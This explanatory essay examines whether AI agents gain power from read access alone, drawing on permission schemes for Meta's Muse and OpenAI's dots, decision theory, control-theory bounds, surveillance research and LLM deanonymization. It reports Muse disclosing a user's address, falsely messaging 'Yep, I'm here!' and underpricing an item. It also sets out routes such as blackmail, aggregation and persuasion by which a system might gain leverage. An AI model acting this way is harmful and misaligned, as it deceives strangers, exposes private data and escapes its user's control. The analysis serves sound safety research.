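# Whether an AI system gains power from information alone, without the means to act

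## What it means to read, to send and to act

Many AI systems are allowed to read large stores of records, messages and sensor data, but often not to change any of it. People in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether this access alone gives a system power. Some think a system that knows enough can achieve its aims through forecasts, trades, threats and persuasion. Others think real control requires the ability to alter records, move money or operate machines. The question began to matter in everyday life in the autumn of 2026, when Meta and OpenAI offered the public AI agents, which use the same language models as chatbots but run in a loop, so they can keep working on tasks while their users are away.

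In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent, Muse, sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had struck a deal with a buyer and given him Robb's home address for the pickup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb was out and knew nothing about it. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* recounts that the buyer, who had driven for half an hour, waited and left angry, and the sale fell through.

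Muse had not read very much. Robb had given it access to his Marketplace profile, and KSL, which carried the same Associated Press story, adds that his pickup address was in a template for the agent's replies to buyers. Muse sent a few messages: an acceptance, an address and a false statement that Robb was there. It didn't operate any machine, but the buyer, a stranger, relied on those messages and drove to Robb's building for his own reasons.

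If Muse had read the address but not sent it to anyone, no buyer would have turned up. The message the man received at the door wasn't based on anything Muse had read, because Muse had no way to check whether Robb was home, as it told Robb afterwards.

### Four kinds of access

Read access is permission to see records, messages or sensor data without changing them. An output channel is any route by which a system's output reaches a person or another program, such as a chat window, an email or a log file that an engineer reads once a month. Write access is permission to change records, move money or send commands to machines directly. Actuation is a physical change that a machine makes at a system's command, such as closing a valve or opening a lock.

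Users and administrators let an AI system read, send and act by giving it separate permissions. Each specific permission, such as reading an inbox or starting a payment, is called an access grant. The grant is often a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act as an authorised user.

Product language draws the lines a little differently, and the difference causes confusion. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists actions that may need extra review, and the list puts sending an email beside deleting a file and making a purchase. All of these count as "making changes", as opposed to reading. But an email to a person does nothing further until the person responds to it. A deleted file is gone whether or not anyone responds. For the question of power that gap is the whole dispute, so sending belongs under output channels, and "write access" keeps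 its narrower sense. (A message to another program is a harder case, because the program may treat it as a command.)

Systems fall into three kinds, according to their output. A sealed system reads and outputs nothing. A reporting system reads and reports its findings to people. An acting system reads and also changes things itself, through write access or actuation.

Sealed systems hardly exist outside thought experiments, since nobody pays to run a program whose results no one will see. Reporting systems are common, and they range from those that can reach a single user to those that can reach anyone with an email address. Muse is an acting system, because it can fill in forms and pay for things, but as far as the published accounts show, it used only messages in the keyboard sale. A reporting system that could contact strangers could have sent the same buyer to the same door.

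AI systems that companies call "read-only" nearly always report what they read. Jacob DePriest, who runs information technology and security at the password company 1Password, gives a typical workplace case in IT Brew's *How 1Password CIO Jacob DePriest thinks about approving internal AI tools* (2026). An employee wants an agent that reads their calendar every day and summarises what they need to do, and DePriest says a "read-only" setting may be enough for that. Even with that setting, the summary is meant to change what the employee does that day.

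OpenAI's agents, called dots, show the same thing on a larger scale. When a dot has no task, it does background research with tools that OpenAI describes as read-only. These tools cannot send messages, change what is in an app, or control the user's browser or computer. Yet Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes the company saying that dots can message their users with "progress, questions, or decisions that need you". The restriction applies to the user's apps, so a dot can still tell the user what it finds, and the user can do everything the research tools cannot. What a dot reads can therefore lead to action. In OpenAI's own example, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

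### What the agents of late 2026 may do

Muse works from its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. Meta (2026) says Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate for its user and pay through a checkout service that issues a one-time card number. It can also use a person's passwords without seeing them. Users choose which apps to connect and what Muse may do in each, such as only reading email or also sending it. A second program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. A permission can cover a whole service or be limited to one task, transaction or period of time.

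By default, Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Robb's case shows how a user can turn off that protection without noticing. He had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Marketplace, but he told reporters he had still expected the agent to check with him before it accepted an offer or shared his address. His choice allowed the agent to disclose the address without asking. It does not explain a separate mistake, which Meta acknowledged, in which Muse seemingly offered another of his items for $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta executives also told Axios that if an agent asks about every small step, people start approving requests by reflex, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on asking.

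Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, have a similar reach. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can work with more than 4,000 apps. A user can also connect a dot to their own PC and let it control the machine. Custom Rules sort a dot's actions into those it may take independently, those that need approval and those it may not take, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

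For the apps themselves, dots rely on the permission settings that ChatGPT already had. There are up to four:

- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but makes it ask before changing anything.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves minor changes automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. The standard account-wide menu does not offer it, though a single app or connected account may.

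A dot can use any connections its user has already given ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out that these may be more than the user remembers. It also notes that purchases through OpenAI's own wallet need approval and a biometric check, but that a dot can also make approved purchases with a card saved on a shop's website.

In offices, the boundaries depend on more people. OpenAI sells workspace agents that a company's staff can share. Its *Workspace agents security overview* lists what an agent can draw on, including its instructions, attached files, connected apps, memory if someone has switched it on and, if it runs in Slack, the context of the channel. How much information the agent can reach depends on the permissions in the underlying systems and on whose account it signs in with. It can use a shared account, so that the people running it need not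 sign in themselves. Actions that change things are set to "Always ask" by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, but for some apps that setting can be changed to "Never ask".

In these products, reading is the first permission on the menu and the first that a user can stop approving case by case. That ordering makes sense if harm comes mainly from changing things, but less sense if harm can also come from knowing them. The companies' own documents cover part of this problem. OpenAI's list of risky actions includes sharing sensitive personal, financial or health information, and Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* lists leaking private data and forcing actions on a user's behalf as separate harms. The two are hard to separate in email, because an inbox holds sensitive information and is also a way to reach the outside world, as Thoughtworks'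 *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* points out about an earlier open-source agent. Connecting one app can therefore give an agent both information and a means to act.

Reading is also hard to undo. Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card reads the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Disconnecting the account only stops the agent from reading more.

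### Aggregation, leverage and power

A credit card history is informative by itself, but joining it to other kinds of record can reveal what none of them reveals alone. This is called aggregation. Meta advertises a mild form of it, in which Muse can turn a recipe that someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggest a menu for their dinner party and take account of their friends' dietary restrictions. Aggregation could also help a burglar. Suppose a marketplace listing contains an address, a calendar shows two weeks abroad and a mailbox holds the receipt for an expensive camera. Each record is of little use to a burglar alone, but together they show what there is to steal, where it probably is and when the owner will be away. The records need not belong to the person who granted access. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy told the Associated Press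 that an agent that reads your inbox also reads what your friends and family wrote to you.

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims at, including when others resist. A software system has aims in this sense if its instructions or training steer it towards some results and away from others, whether or not it has an inner life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, and that its effects depend on what it can do, what it has permission to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

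Muse got Robb's buyer to drive for half an hour but failed to sell him a keyboard, so by this definition it had an effect on him but showed rather little power.

Power to do something differs from power over someone. A farmer with a good weather forecast has more power to get the hay in dry, and nobody has to give way to him. Power over a person means being able to get them to do what they would not otherwise have done. An AI system may greatly increase its user's power to do things while having no power over the user or anyone else.

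Leverage is narrower than power. It is the ability to influence a particular person or institution by changing what they know, expect or fear. A system that has read a manager's private messages may have leverage over that manager but no one else in the company. How useful that leverage is depends on what the manager can do.

Having a resource is also different from using it successfully. Secrets, forecasts and detailed profiles of people's habits are all resources. To coerce someone with a secret, its holder has to choose a person to whom it matters and reach them, and that person has to believe the threat and give in. The attempt can fail at any of these steps. A list of what a system can read measures its resources but not how often attempts to use them would fail.

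The dispute over whether an AI system gains power by reading concerns what the system itself could bring about in pursuit of an aim that its user may not share. People also misuse AI for their own aims. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes well-documented cases in which people used AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail, though systematic data on how common or severe these cases are remain scarce. In those cases a person supplies the aim and collects the proceeds, so the power at stake is that person's.

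### The two positions

The case that information is enough runs as follows.

1. A system with broad read access can aggregate records and so learn things that no single record reveals.
2. What it learns allows it to predict what people, firms and prices will do, often better than they can themselves.
3. Good predictions make money in markets. Secrets extract compliance from those who fear exposure. Knowledge of a person's beliefs and worries makes it easier to persuade them.
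4. Money, compliance and changed minds bring about outcomes, including outcomes that others resist.
5. So a system with broad read access has power, even if it has no write access at all.

On the view that information is not enough, the same routes depend on a human intermediary, a person who carries out in the world what a system advises, requests, pays for or demands.

1. A prediction changes nothing until someone, or some other system, acts on it.
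2. Each route therefore needs a further party. A trade needs an account and somebody willing to place the order, blackmail needs a victim who gives in, and persuasion needs a listener who goes on to do something.
3. That party can refuse, delay, check the story with a colleague or call the police.
4. A system that depends on others in this way can achieve only as much as they go along with.
5. So this dependence is the limit on its power, and real control requires write access or actuation.

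The first argument is framed in terms of read access, but its third step assumes an output channel. A sealed system could complete only the first two steps, which is consistent with the second argument. For reporting systems, both sides agree that someone must receive the output. They disagree about how reliably that person will do what the output steers them towards, and about whether the system can turn to someone else if the first person refuses.

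## What information is worth when nothing can be done with it

Neither side of the dispute thinks a sealed system has power. Their reasons also show how little such a system would need before its knowledge gave it power.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, includes a method for pricing information. Ronald Howard set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company bidding for a government contract. The lowest bid wins, and no bidder sees the others' bids. Howard asked how much the company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid.

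Say the company expects the job to cost 480 and the lowest rival bid to be about 1,100, give or take 120. Without the spy, its best bid is about 966, which wins roughly 87% of the time and brings an expected profit of about 422. With the spy's report, the company can bid just below the rival every time, which raises its expected profit to about 620, so the report is worth about 198.

Now suppose the government bars the company from bidding. The report is just as accurate, but the company will earn nothing from the contract whether or not it reads the report, so the report is worth nothing to it. It could sell the report to a company that can bid, but it would need an output channel to do so.

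### Knowing the weather and changing it

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing. *Sequential Decisions*, in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 100 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Taking it scores 20 on a dry day and 70 on a wet one. The person sees only an unreliable forecast of sunny, cloudy or rainy. Their best policy is to take the umbrella when the forecast is rainy and leave it otherwise, for an expected score of 77.

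Someone who knew the weather for certain would take the umbrella on exactly the wet days and score 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. *The Value of Information and Control* therefore calculates that perfect information is worth 91 − 77 = 14 to a person who already has the forecast. No better forecast of any kind could be worth more than that to them.

Part of the forecast is worth nothing. A sunny forecast and a cloudy one both lead to the umbrella staying at home, so a cruder forecast of "rainy" or "not rainy" would also give 77. And a person who owns no umbrella scores 0.7 × 100 = 70 whether they have perfect information, the forecast or no idea at all. In general, if the best choice is the same whatever someone learns, learning it has no value for that choice. (People may like knowing things for their own sake, but that gives them no power.)

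Information never has negative value in this theory, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof assumes that the observation is free and that making it does not affect the events on which the outcome depends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the unqualified conclusion as false and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. The second assumption can fail when people know they are being observed and change their behaviour, which is the most promising exception to the claim that reading alone does nothing.

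The value of control is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by setting a variable instead of leaving it to chance. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?* compares a clairvoyant, who charges for answering a question, with a wizard, who can perform one specific miracle. Neither is worth paying if the client's mind is already made up. In its umbrella example, a wizard who could keep the day dry would raise the score to 100, 9 more than the clairvoyant could.

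Control is not always so clearly worth more than information, and sometimes it is worth less. Poole and Mackworth show this with a fire alarm, which may go off because of a fire or because someone has tampered with it. A decision-maker may receive a report that people are leaving the building. They can check for smoke and then decide whether to call the fire department. Checking subtracts 20 from utility, calling subtracts 200, and not calling when there is a fire subtracts 5,000. The expected utilities are therefore negative, and the best are those closest to zero.

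| What the decision-maker has | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The original problem | −22.6 |
| Knowledge of whether anyone tampered with the alarm | −20.9 |
| Control over tampering | −20.7 |
| Control over smoke, without seeing whether there is a fire | −23.2 |
| Control over smoke, while seeing whether there is a fire | −2.0 |

Knowing about tampering gains 1.7 and controlling it gains 1.9, so knowledge alone provides about nine-tenths of the benefit. Making or preventing smoke without seeing the fire is worse than leaving the smoke alone, because it destroys the clue that smoke normally gives. In the last row, the gain comes entirely from seeing the fire, not from controlling the smoke. The decision-maker calls if there is a fire and doesn't call otherwise, so the smoke no longer matters.

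The same figures can be used to calculate what the telephone is worth. A decision-maker who sees every fire loses 200 only when there is one, so an expected utility of −2.0 implies a 1% chance of fire. Without a phone, even someone who sees every fire would lose 5,000 in 1% of cases, or 50 on average. Someone with a phone but no information would do best never to call, since calling every time would lose 200, and so would also lose 50 on average. Neither the phone nor the information is worth anything alone, but together they reduce the expected loss from 50 to 2. A wizard who prevented fires altogether would save only the remaining 2.

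This is close to the best example for the view that information alone gives power. The phone is only an output channel and the fire department is the human intermediary, but together they deliver nearly everything that direct control over fire could. Poole and Mackworth didn't include a variable for whether the fire department comes, and they had no reason to, since fire departments do come when called. An AI system couldn't rely on people to respond this way if it were trying to get them to do something they would rather not do.

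### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

Calling or not calling is a single yes-or-no choice. A result in control theory describes how much any such choice can achieve, and it distinguishes what a controller knows from what its actions reflect. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) measured control by entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A system whose state is certain has 0 bits of entropy, a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has 1, and a five-digit binary string with all 32 possibilities equally likely has 5.

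The bound is

ΔH ≤ ΔH(max, blind) + I(X;A)

and its parts are as follows.

- X is the state of the system before the controller acts, A is the action, and Y is the state afterwards.
- ΔH is H(X) − H(Y), the entropy that disappears between the two.
- ΔH(max, blind) is the most entropy that any controller could remove without looking at the system first, starting from whatever distribution of states suits it best.
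- I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, or how many bits an onlooker would learn about X just by seeing A.

Suppose a lamp in the next room is equally likely to be on or off, and its only control is a button that flips it. Pressing the button without looking leaves the lamp's state just as uncertain, so the blind term is 0. Someone who can see the lamp presses the button only when the lamp is on, so it always ends up off. Their choice of whether to press carries 1 bit of information about the lamp and removes 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows. If an off switch replaces the button, pressing it always leaves the lamp off, and nobody needs to look. Information is therefore unnecessary when the means of action is strong enough, but it can never replace the means of action.

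Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a short proof. Take all the occasions on which a controller that can see performs one particular action, a. On those occasions it does just what a blind controller would do if it always performed a, so it cannot beat the blind maximum:

H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − ΔH(max, blind)

Averaging over all the actions gives the same inequality with A in place of a. Knowing the action can only reduce uncertainty on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Subtracting both sides from H(X) then gives the bound, because mutual information is by definition H(X) − H(X|A). The blind term has to cover every starting distribution because, once the controller has looked, each of its actions starts from a different distribution.

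A guessing game illustrates the bound. A computer secretly picks a five-digit binary string, with all 32 equally likely, and the player types in a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A player who sees none of the digits can do no better than to type the same string every time, say 11111, which gives the output about 4.94 bits of entropy. Seeing one digit before typing lowers the entropy to about 4.85 bits, seeing two lowers it to just over 4.63, and seeing four lowers it to about 2.83. A player who sees all five matches the string every time, which lowers the entropy to 0, so more than half of the total reduction comes from the fifth digit.

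The bound is an upper limit and doesn't predict what a player will achieve. In this game the blind term is 1 bit, the amount a blind player would remove if the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111. The bound therefore allows a player who uses two digits to remove up to 3 bits, but such a player actually removes less than 0.4.

I(X;A) depends on the action taken, not on what the controller knows, and this matters most for sealed systems. A player who sees all five digits but has a broken keyboard that can type only 11111 knows the whole string, but an onlooker would learn nothing about it from what the player typed. I(X;A) is 0 and the output has 4.94 bits of entropy, the same as for a blindfolded player, because the player's knowledge can't affect what they type.

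A player can also act on knowledge and gain nothing. One who sees the string and types the opposite of every digit has the full 5 bits of mutual information but never matches, so the output keeps all 5 bits of entropy. This is slightly worse than guessing blind, which occasionally produces a match.

Touchette and Lloyd likewise argue that measuring any system reduces uncertainty only for those who know the result. To reduce it for everyone else, a controller has to act on the system directly.

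The mutual information I(X;A), measured in bits, cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of available actions. A system that can only switch a warning light on or off can therefore convey at most one bit of what it knows with each signal, no matter how many inboxes it has read.

### What the bound leaves out

Entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, but someone with an aim also cares which outcome occurs. A lamp that is always on has the same entropy as one that is always off. Similarly, a person who must dress for the weather and go out to finish an errand can make the result certain by staying at home every day, since the errand never gets done. This is perfect control on the entropy measure, and it requires no information about the weather. Touchette and Lloyd call limiting entropy a prerequisite for control and accept that control involves more than that.

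A measure of power has to include aims. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, take a step towards such a measure. They note that the Touchette–Lloyd bound covers only entropy reduction over a single time step, and instead consider an agent that collects rewards over many steps. Its environment has n states, with m actions available in each. At the start, every possible way for the environment to respond is equally likely.

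In an environment with n states and m actions, the agent's best policy provably carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, whatever the rewards are, as long as some states have higher rewards than others. There are mⁿ possible policies, and each is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is best rules out all but 1/mⁿ of those environments. With three states and two actions, the best policy carries 3 bits.

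The result supports the information side in one respect, because an agent's choices must reflect a good deal about the world for it to do as well as possible. But it does not follow that an agent that knows a lot will succeed. If an agent has only one action available in each state, then m is 1, log m is 0, and its policy carries no information, however much the agent has observed.

### Empowerment

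Another approach drops goals altogether and asks how much difference an agent could make if it wanted to. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated acting on the world as sending a message through it. The agent performs a sequence of n actions, the world responds, and the agent's own sensor then picks up some result. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the largest number of bits about the actions that could show up in the sensor reading:

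empowerment = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here the A's are the actions, S is the sensor reading n steps after the start, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable results has 3 bits of empowerment. If its actions make no difference to what it senses, its empowerment is zero. A system with no actuation channel therefore has zero empowerment, even if it receives every camera feed in a city.

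Reading can raise a system's empowerment if it already has a channel through which to act. Klyubin and colleagues point out that knowing the state of the channel may increase its capacity, just as someone who knows which doors are locked can reach more rooms. This is consistent with the fire alarm example, where the phone and the knowledge were each useless without the other.

Empowerment has two weaknesses as a measure of power. First, it counts only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the case of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. Even if a neurosurgeon sees it happen, it doesn't count unless the person perceives the result. Similarly, if a system's messages ruined a stranger's life, that would add nothing to the system's empowerment if it never received any sign of the effect. Second, empowerment gives every distinguishable result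 the same weight. A switchboard for twenty desk lamps provides 20 bits of empowerment and a button that shuts down a power station provides one, but few people would call the switchboard more powerful.

### The effect of being watched

All of these results assume that observing a system does not change it. But people may change what they do if they believe someone is watching them, and then an AI system that only reads would seem to affect the world without an output channel.

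In letters written in 1787, Jeremy Bentham described the panopticon, a prison design in which the cells form a ring around a central lodge. An inspector in the lodge can see into every cell, but blinds stop the prisoners from seeing the inspector. Since they can never tell whether anyone is looking, they have reason to behave at all times as if someone were. Michel Foucault used the design in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) as a model of how modern institutions work. He argued that prisoners who know they are visible begin to police themselves, so the effect continues even when the lodge is empty.

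In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney used the disclosures as a natural experiment, tracking views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, for 32 months from January 2012. Monthly views rose to about 3 million just before the disclosures, then fell to about 2.2 million within two months. The long-term trend also turned from growth to decline. Penney found no similar break in groups of less sensitive articles, though other things may have reduced interest in terrorism that summer.

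In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. They had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity, including how likely a search was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and then compared search volumes in eleven countries before and after June 2013. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble fell. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. The changes were much smaller than the one Penney found.

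The clearest evidence on the other side comes from a trial of body-worn cameras by the police in Washington, D.C., which David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). The department randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers, while another 1,035 went without. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on use of force, complaints from the public, arrests or court outcomes. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, which could have hidden some of the difference. Even so, the trial was much larger than the ones that had made the cameras popular. In the best known of those, in Rialto, California, 54 officers wore cameras on some shifts and not on others, and shifts without cameras had about twice as many uses of force.

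### Whether watching needs an enforcer

Bentham's inspector could have prisoners punished, and the National Security Agency belongs to a government that can arrest people. So people in these cases may be responding to what the watcher, or someone behind the watcher, might do.

Experiments with pictures of eyes come close to testing whether people respond to the mere feeling of being watched, since a picture can't punish anyone. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts alternated images of eyes and flowers each week above an honesty box for drinks in a university coffee room. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (2006), they reported that people paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. Later studies often failed to find a similar effect. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on generosity in two meta-analyses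 and found no overall effect. If the mere feeling of being watched changed how people behave, the pictures should have had a clearer effect.

Having someone who can enforce the rules isn't enough either. Superiors could discipline the officers in Washington and courts could see the footage, but the officers' measured behaviour stayed the same. It may matter whether people expect the watcher to use what it sees. Barak Ariel and colleagues found a hint of this in 2016, when they compared camera trials at several police forces. Where officers followed the rule to keep the camera running and tell people about it, use of force was 37% lower than without cameras. Where officers chose for themselves when to record, it was 71% higher. The researchers sorted the trials into these groups afterwards, so the forces may have differed in other ways too.

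On balance, the evidence favours the view that being watched changes people's behaviour because they expect consequences, though none of these studies varied the enforcer while keeping the watching the same. The Wikipedia readers show that this expectation can be enough without anyone being punished, since few of them can have known of anyone arrested for reading Wikipedia.

For the sealed system, it matters more that something has to make people believe they are being watched. The National Security Agency had been collecting data for years before June 2013, but Penney's readers changed their habits only after newspapers reported it. Prisoners in the panopticon likewise respond to the building and to what their jailers have told them about it.

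A sealed watcher also cannot steer the effect. The prisoners behave the same way whether the inspector sees a riot, sees nothing or has left. Because the watcher's contribution doesn't depend on what it observes, I(X;A) in the Touchette–Lloyd bound is zero, as it was for the player with the broken keyboard. Whoever builds the prison may get the obedience they wanted, which is a form of power, but that power belongs to the builder, who would have just as much of it if the lodge were empty.

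An inspector who watches a prison gains power from what he sees once he can ring a bell to call the guards. A bell that rings when a prisoner picks at a lock carries only one bit, but that bit matters a great deal if guards come running. An output channel's capacity in bits is therefore a poor measure of how much power it gives. A million-line log file gives a system no power if the engineer never opens it, while a yes-or-no signal can send out fire engines, or move money if a trader has an account and knows how much to stake on the signal. How far a sender can sway a listener by choosing what to reveal is a separate problem, which economists study as Bayesian persuasion. The open question here is how narrow an output channel can be and still give a system power.

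## Prediction: what joined-up records allow a system to foresee

A system can do more with any output channel if it knows who people are, where they will be and what is about to happen. Joined-up records reveal identities and daily routines rather well, but even very good records are a poor guide to how a person's life will go. AI systems now forecast public events, such as elections and interest-rate decisions, about as well as the best human forecasters.

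### How a few records single someone out

Suppose a phone company publishes the location records of its million customers in one city, with the names removed. Someone looking for a particular customer knows four places that customer went last week: a railway station at eight on Monday, an office district at eleven, a gym on Tuesday evening and a cinema on Saturday night. If one customer in a hundred fits each clue, and the clues are unrelated, the station leaves 10,000 candidates, the office district leaves 100 and the gym leaves one. The cinema is a check, since a wrong candidate would have only a 1% chance of fitting it.

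Real clues overlap, because people who use the same station often work in the same district, but a handful is still usually enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which four points in space and time singled out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. It also cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that 87% of Americans have a combination of postcode, birth date and sex that nobody else shares.

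Once the searcher has matched a record to a name, they can use the rest of the record to infer more about that person. The phone's usual place at night is probably the customer's home, and its usual place on weekdays is probably their workplace. A weekly hour at a clinic suggests an illness, and a second phone at the same address every night suggests a partner. In 2009, Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer reported that they could infer 95% of the friendships among 94 phone users just from their calls and how often they were near each other.

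People also reveal who they are in what they write, by mentioning an employer, a home town or an unusual hobby. This used to put few anonymous accounts at risk, because a skilled investigator needed hours to match such clues. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the details that directly identified them, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each had written. At a cost of $1 to $4 per person, the agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the others.

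These people had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most anonymous users would be. The researchers also split the activity of individual Reddit users between different film forums and tried to match the halves. When they required 99% of the matches to be right, their system found only 2.8% of the true ones. But the agent also appears to have identified nine of 33 scientists from interviews that had been partly redacted to protect their identities. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use the same clues a human investigator would, but at a lower cost. Because a search takes a few dollars per person instead of several hours of an investigator's work, it's possible to look for everyone rather than a chosen few.

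### Routines

A person's routine is the easiest part of their future to predict. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of location records from 50,000 phone users. About 70% of the time, users were at the place they visited most often at that hour of the week. The researchers estimated from the regularity of the records that a perfect algorithm could predict a typical user's location up to 93% of the time.

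The remaining hours are often the ones that matter. A system that predicted Matt Robb would be at home late in the evening might well have been right on most nights, but it would have been wrong on the night the buyer came for the keyboard. A location history holds little information about such exceptions, but a calendar or an inbox may hold much more because people write down plans that break their routine.

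### The course of a life

Predicting whether someone will lose their job or do well at school is much harder. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, a contest that used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child. Contestants received thousands of facts about each family, covering the child's birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), and whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, or an adult had lost a job or taken job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how the 160 teams' methods ranged from models built on sociological theory to ones that started with as many variables as possible.

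The organisers scored entries by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best entries reached only 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. At an R² of 0.23, the typical error is about 12% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The winners did only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables an expert had picked.

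Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, they report training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes were those that change slowly or follow from biology, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did about as well as the best complex model.

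Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and a survey of a few thousand families, so newer methods or bigger datasets might do better. In the Netherlands, 147 researchers tried both when asked to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some worked from a survey of 1,382 people, and some from government registers that covered about 6 million people and recorded income, education, housing and family ties going back to the 1990s.

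*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model built on the registers identified 64% of the people who went on to have a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one. The best survey model identified 66%, and 91% of its picks were right. Two of the most advanced methods, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories, did slightly worse on the registers than an older method based on decision trees. Training on more people would not have helped much either, since the register model improved little after the first 100,000.

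The small survey had the advantage of asking people whether they intended to have a child, and a model using only their answers to that question beat most of the entries. A system that only reads has no output channel, so it would need someone else to ask. It might find the same intentions in private messages if it had access to them, but the Dutch registers contained no messages, and the organisers had left out medical records as too sensitive.

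Poor predictions about individuals matter less when a system can choose its targets. Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those three years, compared with 55% of those the best model picked out. A company selling prams would pay for that list despite the errors. But someone who needed to know whether a particular couple would have a child, and trusted the model when it picked them, would still be wrong nearly half the time.

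Other kinds of record may be more revealing. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that essays written in childhood by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But a child's writing already shows some of the abilities being predicted, and it shows much less about later events such as being evicted at 40.

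Another approach is to build a "digital twin", a language model instructed to answer as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from long interviews and tested them on a standard social survey. A score of 1 meant that a twin matched a person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. The twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 with survey answers added. Twins that knew only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so the interviews added less than the 0.83 suggests. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score fell to 0.66.

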